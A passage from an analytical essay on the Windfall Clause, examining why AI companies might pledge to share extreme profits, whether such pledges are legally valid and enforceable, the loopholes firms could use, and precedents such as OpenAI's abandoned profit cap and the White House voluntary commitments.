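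Public distrust is another plausible motive. In the AP-NORC poll that AP reported alongside Musk's promise, 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast, 27% thought the pace was about right and 8% thought it was too slow. A company about to sell shares to the public has reason to worry about these results. However, the poll question was about speed, and someone who thinks AI is moving too fast may not be much reassured to learn that a developer has set aside 5% of its stock.

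On July 6, 2026, President Donald Trump said that technology companies "making tremendous amounts of money" would make "a contribution to the people of our country". He told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, "You know what I'm talking about", but declined to explain what form the contribution might take (Chow, 2026, *Trump hints at public ‘contribution’ from US AI firms, sparking speculation*). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has also talked to lawmakers of both parties about sharing equity in AI companies with the public.

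Anthropic had particular reason to take the government seriously. In June the Trump administration had issued an emergency export control order that forced the company to suspend worldwide access to its newest models. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that fear of this sort of power should make firms more willing to share, and by 2026 the government had shown it would use that power. Still, Trump's remark and the Fund were three months apart, and a fund that might pay anyone, or nobody, seems poorly suited to satisfying a president who wants money for Americans. Musk's promise fits Trump's words better, but Musk has a more direct way to win political allies. He has given more than $276 million since July to help Republicans keep control of Congress.

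All these pressures were present at once, so it is impossible to tell from the timing which of them mattered, and the motives can only be inferred. OpenAI is a partial comparison. It faced the same public and government, but it planned its IPO for the following year, and it had proposed a public fund without setting aside new shares of its own. Anthropic's coming share sale might explain the difference. It might equally be that OpenAI had less need of a new fund because a nonprofit already controlled it.

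Experts on philanthropy responded politely but cautiously. Phil Buchanan, president of the Center for Effective Philanthropy, welcomed the commitment but told Pollard and Grantham-Philips that he was "not going to get too excited" before seeing evidence of what was happening. Mittendorf saw it mainly as a statement of what the company meant to do later. Both reservations concern what Anthropic left open, so a firm that signed an enforceable contract might well earn more credit.

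The extra goodwill from a binding pledge may not be worth the loss of control. Anthropic got wide coverage and a successful IPO with a pledge that its board can still interpret as it likes. If a discretionary fund brings a firm most of the goodwill, the firm has less reason to accept a binding clause.

### Pressure from staff

Employees have extracted a promise from a large AI developer before. In 2018 Google was helping the US Defense Department analyze drone footage with AI under Project Maven. Several thousand employees signed a letter asking the company to withdraw and to promise never to build technology for war, and some resigned. Within months Google said it would not renew the contract. It also published AI principles, promising not to develop AI for weapons or for surveillance that violated international norms.

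Google removed that promise in February 2025. Its executives argued that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments should work together on national security. The 2018 protest shows that scarce and valuable staff can win a public commitment quickly. But the employees had no contract, so they could not enforce the promise when the company's view of military work changed. Ortutay notes that Google's motto "Don't Be Evil", which appeared in its 2004 IPO prospectus, was not legally binding either.

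The staff disputes of 2026 were about safety. In September an Anthropic researcher resigned with a warning about AI's threat to humanity. AP reports that the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business afterwards said that development needed to slow down. The resignation may have contributed to these statements, but the order of events alone does not prove that it did. Saying that the industry should slow down also does not commit any single firm to anything.

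In October OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. According to the Associated Press, the company called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that they broke its rules on handling sensitive information. The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, an outside organization that evaluates AI models, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job. The researchers also fear that the way OpenAI communicated about the dismissals has discouraged open disagreement. OpenAI says the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". If the researchers are right, the case shows that a firm can respond to internal pressure by removing the people who apply it, though by OpenAI's account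 it has little bearing on staff pressure.

These employees wanted limits on how customers use AI, or more caution in building it. None of them was asking for a share of the profits to go to the public, and there seems to be no public case of staff at an AI company demanding something like the Clause. This matters for the recruitment argument because the studies of job seekers measure whether people like a generous employer, not whether they would campaign for one. An engineer who would resign over weapons work may be content with a firm that keeps its profits, particularly if they own shares in it.

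Staff members' own giving is better evidence of what they want. About half of Anthropic's employees take part in its matching program, according to ABC News' *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to a new 'public benefit' fund* (2026). Token Runner found in the filing that the program cost the company $541 million in 2025, about 4% of its operating expenses. Even after adjusting for inflation, that is more than three times the yearly cost of the Clause in the corrected 2060 example. So at least one leading AI firm has been willing to spend more on giving that many of its staff support than the Clause might cost.

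The same staff might not value the Clause as highly. An employee who joins a matching program presumably has some say over which causes benefit, and sees the company add to the gift. Under the Clause, a distributor would choose the causes, and the money would probably arrive long after the employee had left. A firm that mainly wants to please its staff would probably do better to match their donations.

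## Whether a signatory would keep the pledge

Customers, staff and officials have little reason to reward a promise they do not expect the firm to keep. But a firm risks little by making a promise it could easily escape. A cynical firm would therefore prefer a pledge that looks binding but isn't, and outsiders who suspect this will want to see the terms before they give the firm any credit for signing.

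### Whether directors may sign

More large American companies are incorporated in Delaware than in any other state. Delaware law lets a company give to charity, but its directors must use that power in the company's interest. If a shareholder sues, judges apply the business judgment rule, under which they defer to directors' good-faith decisions. Judges also accept goodwill as a benefit to the company, even though nobody can measure it exactly.

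Delaware judges also expect a gift to be "reasonable". Their guide is the federal tax code, which lets a company deduct donations of up to 10% of its taxable income. Under the illustrative schedule, a signatory's payment is more than 10% of its pre-tax profits once those profits exceed about 1.9% of gross world product, or $2.4 trillion in 2026. A shareholder could then argue that the gift is unreasonably large.

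O'Keefe and colleagues reply that this argument relies on hindsight. They think a court should judge the promise by its expected cost when the directors signed it, which is very little for a firm with a remote chance of a windfall. They compare the Clause to stock options. In 2005 Facebook, valued at $100 million earlier that year, granted a large block of options to its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, who exercised them in 2012 and 2013 for a gain of more than $5.3 billion before tax. Paying him that much in 2005 would have been absurd, but the options were worth far less when Facebook granted them.

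The comparison with stock options works well for the cost of the Clause but less well for its benefit. Options give an executive a direct reason to raise the share price, whereas the Clause earns goodwill of uncertain value. Still, the rule would protect directors unless they were grossly negligent in believing that the pledge served the company.

The closest precedent is *Sullivan v. Hammer*, which concerned a company's gift to a museum. The parties disagreed about whether the gift was 7% of the company's net income or between 15% and 17%. Delaware's Chancery Court did not decide which figure was right, but it found the gift "within the range of reasonableness", and the state's Supreme Court upheld the decision. The case is encouraging but weak support, because the Chancery Court was approving a settlement and did not publish its opinion. O'Keefe and colleagues found no modern case in which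 an American court had struck down a corporate gift.

The defense weakens as a windfall gets closer and the expected cost rises. Directors of a public benefit corporation would have more discretion, since their duties extend beyond shareholders' returns.

Shareholders would also have to sue quickly. Delaware courts usually allow three years for a claim that directors breached their duties, starting when the directors act. In *Kahn v. Seaboard*, shareholders sued in 1990 over a ten-year shipping contract from 1986. They argued that each payment was a new wrong, but the court held that any wrong had occurred when the company signed. A shareholder who first objected to the Clause when a windfall arrived decades later would probably be too late.

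### Ways around the contract

Courts do not normally enforce a promise to make a gift, because the recipient gives nothing in return. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that the distributor could take on duties, such as publicizing the firm's generosity, so that the Clause would be an ordinary contract. American courts also tend to enforce charitable pledges under promissory estoppel, a doctrine that protects people who reasonably rely on a promise. California and New York require proof that someone relied on the pledge, but setting up a distributor should satisfy that requirement.

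A binding contract may still have loopholes. A signatory could book its profits in a sister company that never signed. O'Keefe and colleagues propose having the parent company sign and counting the profits of all its subsidiaries, wherever they earn them. This seems adequate, since large companies already publish accounts for the whole group.

Another worry is that the firm will pay out its profits as dividends before the distributor can claim its share. But a company can legally pay dividends only from what remains after accounting for its debts, which would include money due under the Clause. Dividends also don't reduce reported profits, so the firm would owe just as much after paying them.

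A signatory might instead sell its AI to a company that has not signed. O'Keefe and colleagues answer with an example in which the Clause takes two-thirds of the assets' value, a higher rate than any in their schedule. If the assets are worth $9 trillion, shareholders would keep $3 trillion without a sale. If the firm sells them for $6 trillion, the price counts as profit, so the firm owes two-thirds of it and shareholders keep only $2 trillion. Shareholders gain from a sale only if the buyer pays more than $9 trillion, and then the distributor gains too.

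This assumes that the sale price reflects the assets' true value. Insiders might expect a division to earn a windfall soon while outsiders value it at $100 billion. The firm could sell the division for shares in the buyer and pass those shares to its own shareholders. If it had little other profit that year, it would stay below the $128 billion threshold and owe nothing. Its shareholders would then collect the windfall through their shares in the buyer.

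The distributor could argue that such a sale breached the firm's duty to perform the contract in good faith, which American law reads into contracts, but it would have to prove that the insiders knew what they were selling. English courts rarely read such a duty into a contract and often interpret even an explicit one narrowly, according to *England & Wales & Windfalls*, a law student's study of how the Clause would fare there. The study recommends specific prohibitions as well. For example, the firm might have to give the distributor a day's notice before exchanging intellectual property for shares, so that the distributor could ask a court to block the deal.

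The same study notes that if many AI firms signed and publicized it, the British competition regulator might treat this as coordination between competitors, which would make the agreements void. The study describes this as unlikely but advises signatories not to promote the Clause loudly. A firm that followed this advice would lose much of the publicity it signed to get.

O'Keefe and colleagues accept that other loopholes probably remain. For instance, a firm could lower its profits by spending more. They consider tying payments to market value instead, which managers cannot lower without upsetting shareholders. But the firm might then owe money in a year when it made no profit.

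### What a court could award

A signatory might also announce, years before any windfall, that it will not pay. The distributor could sue, but it would have trouble showing what it had lost. Damages for breach of contract are meant to leave the injured party as well off as if the other side had kept its word, so the court would have to estimate the value of a small chance of an enormous payment. English judges try to value such chances but ignore any they consider remote speculation, and American courts require the plaintiff to prove losses with reasonable certainty.

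The low probability of a windfall makes signing lawful, but it also reduces the damages for breaking the pledge. In the 2060 example, the pledge is worth about $1.08 billion on the day of signing. If the firm repudiated it the next day, even a sympathetic court would have little reason to award more than that, and a skeptical one might award nothing.

The problem is worse when the firm knows more than the court. Suppose its managers privately believe there is a 10% chance of a windfall in ten years, which makes escaping the Clause worth about $207 billion. If the judge still believed the odds in the 2060 example, the firm could escape by paying about half a percent of that. *England & Wales & Windfalls* concludes that the lack of good remedies could make the Clause practically unenforceable in England. A firm far ahead of its rivals would be the most tempted to escape, and in Bova and colleagues'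 model such a firm would often be better off without the Clause.

A court could instead order the firm to honor the contract. But judges are reluctant to do this when money would be an adequate remedy, and the Clause is a promise to pay money. They also will not undo a sale to a buyer who acted in good faith. They might be more willing to order a firm to keep a promise to issue a special class of shares, because English courts treat some shares as unique.

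One proposed fix is to have a panel of experts, chosen in advance, put a value on the lost payments. Judges rarely overturn this kind of valuation. However, the firm would push for experts who doubt that AI will produce a windfall, and even impartial experts disagree widely about how fast AI will progress. The experts would also know less than the firm about its prospects.

The contract could also state that both sides regard a windfall as a realistic possibility, which would stop the firm from calling it remote speculation in court. English judges might strike out this statement as a penalty if it led to damages far beyond any legitimate interest of the distributor. The statement would also be awkward for the directors, who would be defending the pledge to shareholders on the ground that a windfall is unlikely. A 1% chance could arguably be both realistic and unlikely, but a firm's lawyers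 might not want to rely on that.

These difficulties mainly concern early exits. Once a firm has earned a windfall, a court can calculate the sum due from the firm's accounts and the schedule, without speculating. A firm that openly repudiated the pledge would also reveal to governments and staff that it expected to become extremely rich. That might deter it more than the damages would, though it could avoid revealing this by quietly selling the AI instead.

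### Suing one of the richest firms in the world

Even a clear claim might fail if the firm could overwhelm whoever brought it. O'Keefe (2022), in *Jan Leike*, published a 2020 critique along these lines by Leike, an AI safety researcher. In Leike's example, a firm earns $11 trillion in a year and could rationally spend up to $10 trillion on lawyers to escape the Clause for that year alone. The contract's drafters might have $10 million, a millionth as much, and would have to anticipate every loophole.

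Leike knew of no legal battle that lopsided. In the "McLibel" case, McDonald's reportedly spent several million dollars suing two campaigners, who spent about £30,000 over ten years. McDonald's outspent them by less than a thousand to one. The campaigners lost, although the judge upheld some of their claims.

The $10 trillion figure assumes a much harsher clause than the illustrative schedule. Under that schedule, a firm with $11 trillion in profits in 2026 would owe about $2 trillion, so it would have no reason to spend more than that to avoid paying. Extra lawyers also become less useful beyond a certain point. It matters more whether the distributor can afford a serious case at all, and a strong claim to hundreds of billions of dollars a year should attract people willing to fund one.

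In the discussion under *Jan Leike*, O'Keefe was "not very sold" on the critique, partly because governments and other companies would also be much richer in such a world and might help with enforcement. O'Keefe favored naming only one or a few recipients, so that somebody would have a strong reason to sue, and making the firm pay their legal costs. O'Keefe's preferred solution was to turn the obligation into a security, a tradable financial claim like a bond, which would probably be easier to enforce.

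None of this helps if the firm can corrupt the courts. O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge that a firm with a windfall would be among the most powerful actors in the world and might bribe or threaten judges and lawmakers. They suggest choosing courts with broad jurisdiction and a good record, and giving the distributor access to any AI that would help the firm in litigation. They admit that the rule of law depends on much more than a contract's wording.

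### How earlier promises have fared

Google kept an early promise to give money, though it later dropped its promise not to build AI for weapons. When it filed to go public in 2004, it said it would give its foundation staff time and "approximately 1% of Google's equity and profits in some form". According to O'Keefe and colleagues, it followed through in 2005. The promise was small and came due within about a year, so it is weak evidence that a firm would keep a pledge under which it might owe a tenth of its profits decades after signing.

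The record on safety promises is more mixed. In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, including testing their models and protecting them from theft. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) broke these down into 30 yes-or-no questions in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* Two researchers independently scored each company on each question, using only what the company had published by the end of 2024. They agreed about three-quarters of the time, and the whole team resolved the disagreements.

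The average score was about 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%, while Apple scored lowest with 13%. Companies did worst on securing model weights, the files a thief would need to copy a model. They averaged 17% on this, and 11 companies scored zero.

A company that scored zero may still have kept its word, because most of the commitments did not require disclosure and a company may have good reasons to keep its security measures secret. But the scoring was lenient in places. Companies that made no audio or image models got full marks for labeling AI-made audio and images, and Wang and colleagues gave credit for helpful steps even when a company's other conduct conflicted with them. Their main criticism is that nobody set up a way to check whether the companies kept their promises. The Clause would be easier to check because anyone could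 compare a public company's accounts with the schedule.

A signatory could also use vague terms to avoid keeping the pledge. Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025) describes several companies that signed safety pledges and then appeared to pull back on disclosure. Google seems to have published its fuller report on Gemini 2.5 Pro only after releasing the model. OpenAI published no safety report for GPT-4.1, saying the model was "not a frontier model". A signatory of the Clause could similarly dispute the meaning of "profits".

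### The end of OpenAI's profit cap

The most relevant precedent is the cap OpenAI once placed on its investors' returns. OpenAI began as a nonprofit. In 2019 it created a company that could take outside investment, but its first investors could earn no more than a hundred times what they put in. Anything above the cap would go to the nonprofit. If a $10 million investment grew to $3 billion, for example, the investor would keep $1 billion and the nonprofit would get the other $2 billion.

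In May 2025 Sam Altman told staff that OpenAI's cap on investors' returns had made sense when a single developer looked likely to dominate AI, but not in a field with many strong companies. That October, OpenAI replaced the cap with ordinary shares and became a public benefit corporation, after agreeing on conditions with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, kept control and received a stake of about 26%, then worth roughly $130 billion. It also received a right to more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold after 15 years. If the number of shares stayed the same, that would put the company's value above $5 trillion.

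The Foundation gained a valuable asset that did not depend on a windfall. But under the cap, nearly all the gains from an extreme success would eventually have gone to the nonprofit. Now most of them will go to other shareholders, unless the Foundation receives a very large number of extra shares. OpenAI therefore weakened its promise for the situation the Windfall Clause is meant to cover, before that situation arose.

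OpenAI could change the cap because that power belonged to the company, its investors and the nonprofit. Investors stood to gain from the change, and nearly the same people ran the company and the nonprofit. *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), a critical campaign website, notes that even after an appointment in September 2026, nine of the Foundation's 11 directors also sit on the company's board. A distributor with an independent board would have had more reason to refuse, or at least to demand a higher price.

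### Who can hold a firm to its mission

Even independent directors may lose such a fight. OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Stokel-Walker (2026) recounts in *As Anthropic Goes Public* that Altman returned four days later, after a staff revolt and heavy pressure from investors, and that most of the directors who had dismissed him left. The board had the legal power to remove him, but the company depended on people who wanted him back.

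Lévesque's *Public Good or Private Gain?* (2026), a report for the AI Now Institute, compares Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. Lévesque concludes that all three resolve conflicts between mission and money in favor of money, despite their very different legal structures. In an official summary, *Coming Soon* (2026), Lévesque expects stock-market listings to weaken the mission further, but also to give campaigners new tools through shareholder activism and securities law.

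These tools have limits. Anthropic's founders can outvote other shareholders on most matters, and shareholders who pushed the company to give would be giving up their own money. Securities law mainly protects investors from being misled, so it would not help the public much if a company had told investors that its board could decide how much to give, as Anthropic has done with its fund.

Public officials could intervene, but their powers vary by state. The Future of Life Institute (2025) notes that Nevada's attorney general can sue a public benefit corporation that departs from its mission, while Delaware's has no independent right to do so. State attorneys general had more leverage over OpenAI because it had started as a charity. A company that was never a charity could avoid that scrutiny.

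The Clause would fill this gap by giving the distributor a right to sue, but someone would also have to watch the distributor. Otherwise, a distributor friendly with the firm could agree to soften the pledge, and few others would have the right to object. Usually only a state attorney general can sue a charity's managers for misusing its money, and attorneys general have little incentive to do so. O'Keefe and colleagues borrow a solution from the legal scholar Geoffrey Manne, in which the charity's founding documents give an outside party the right to monitor its managers and sue them.
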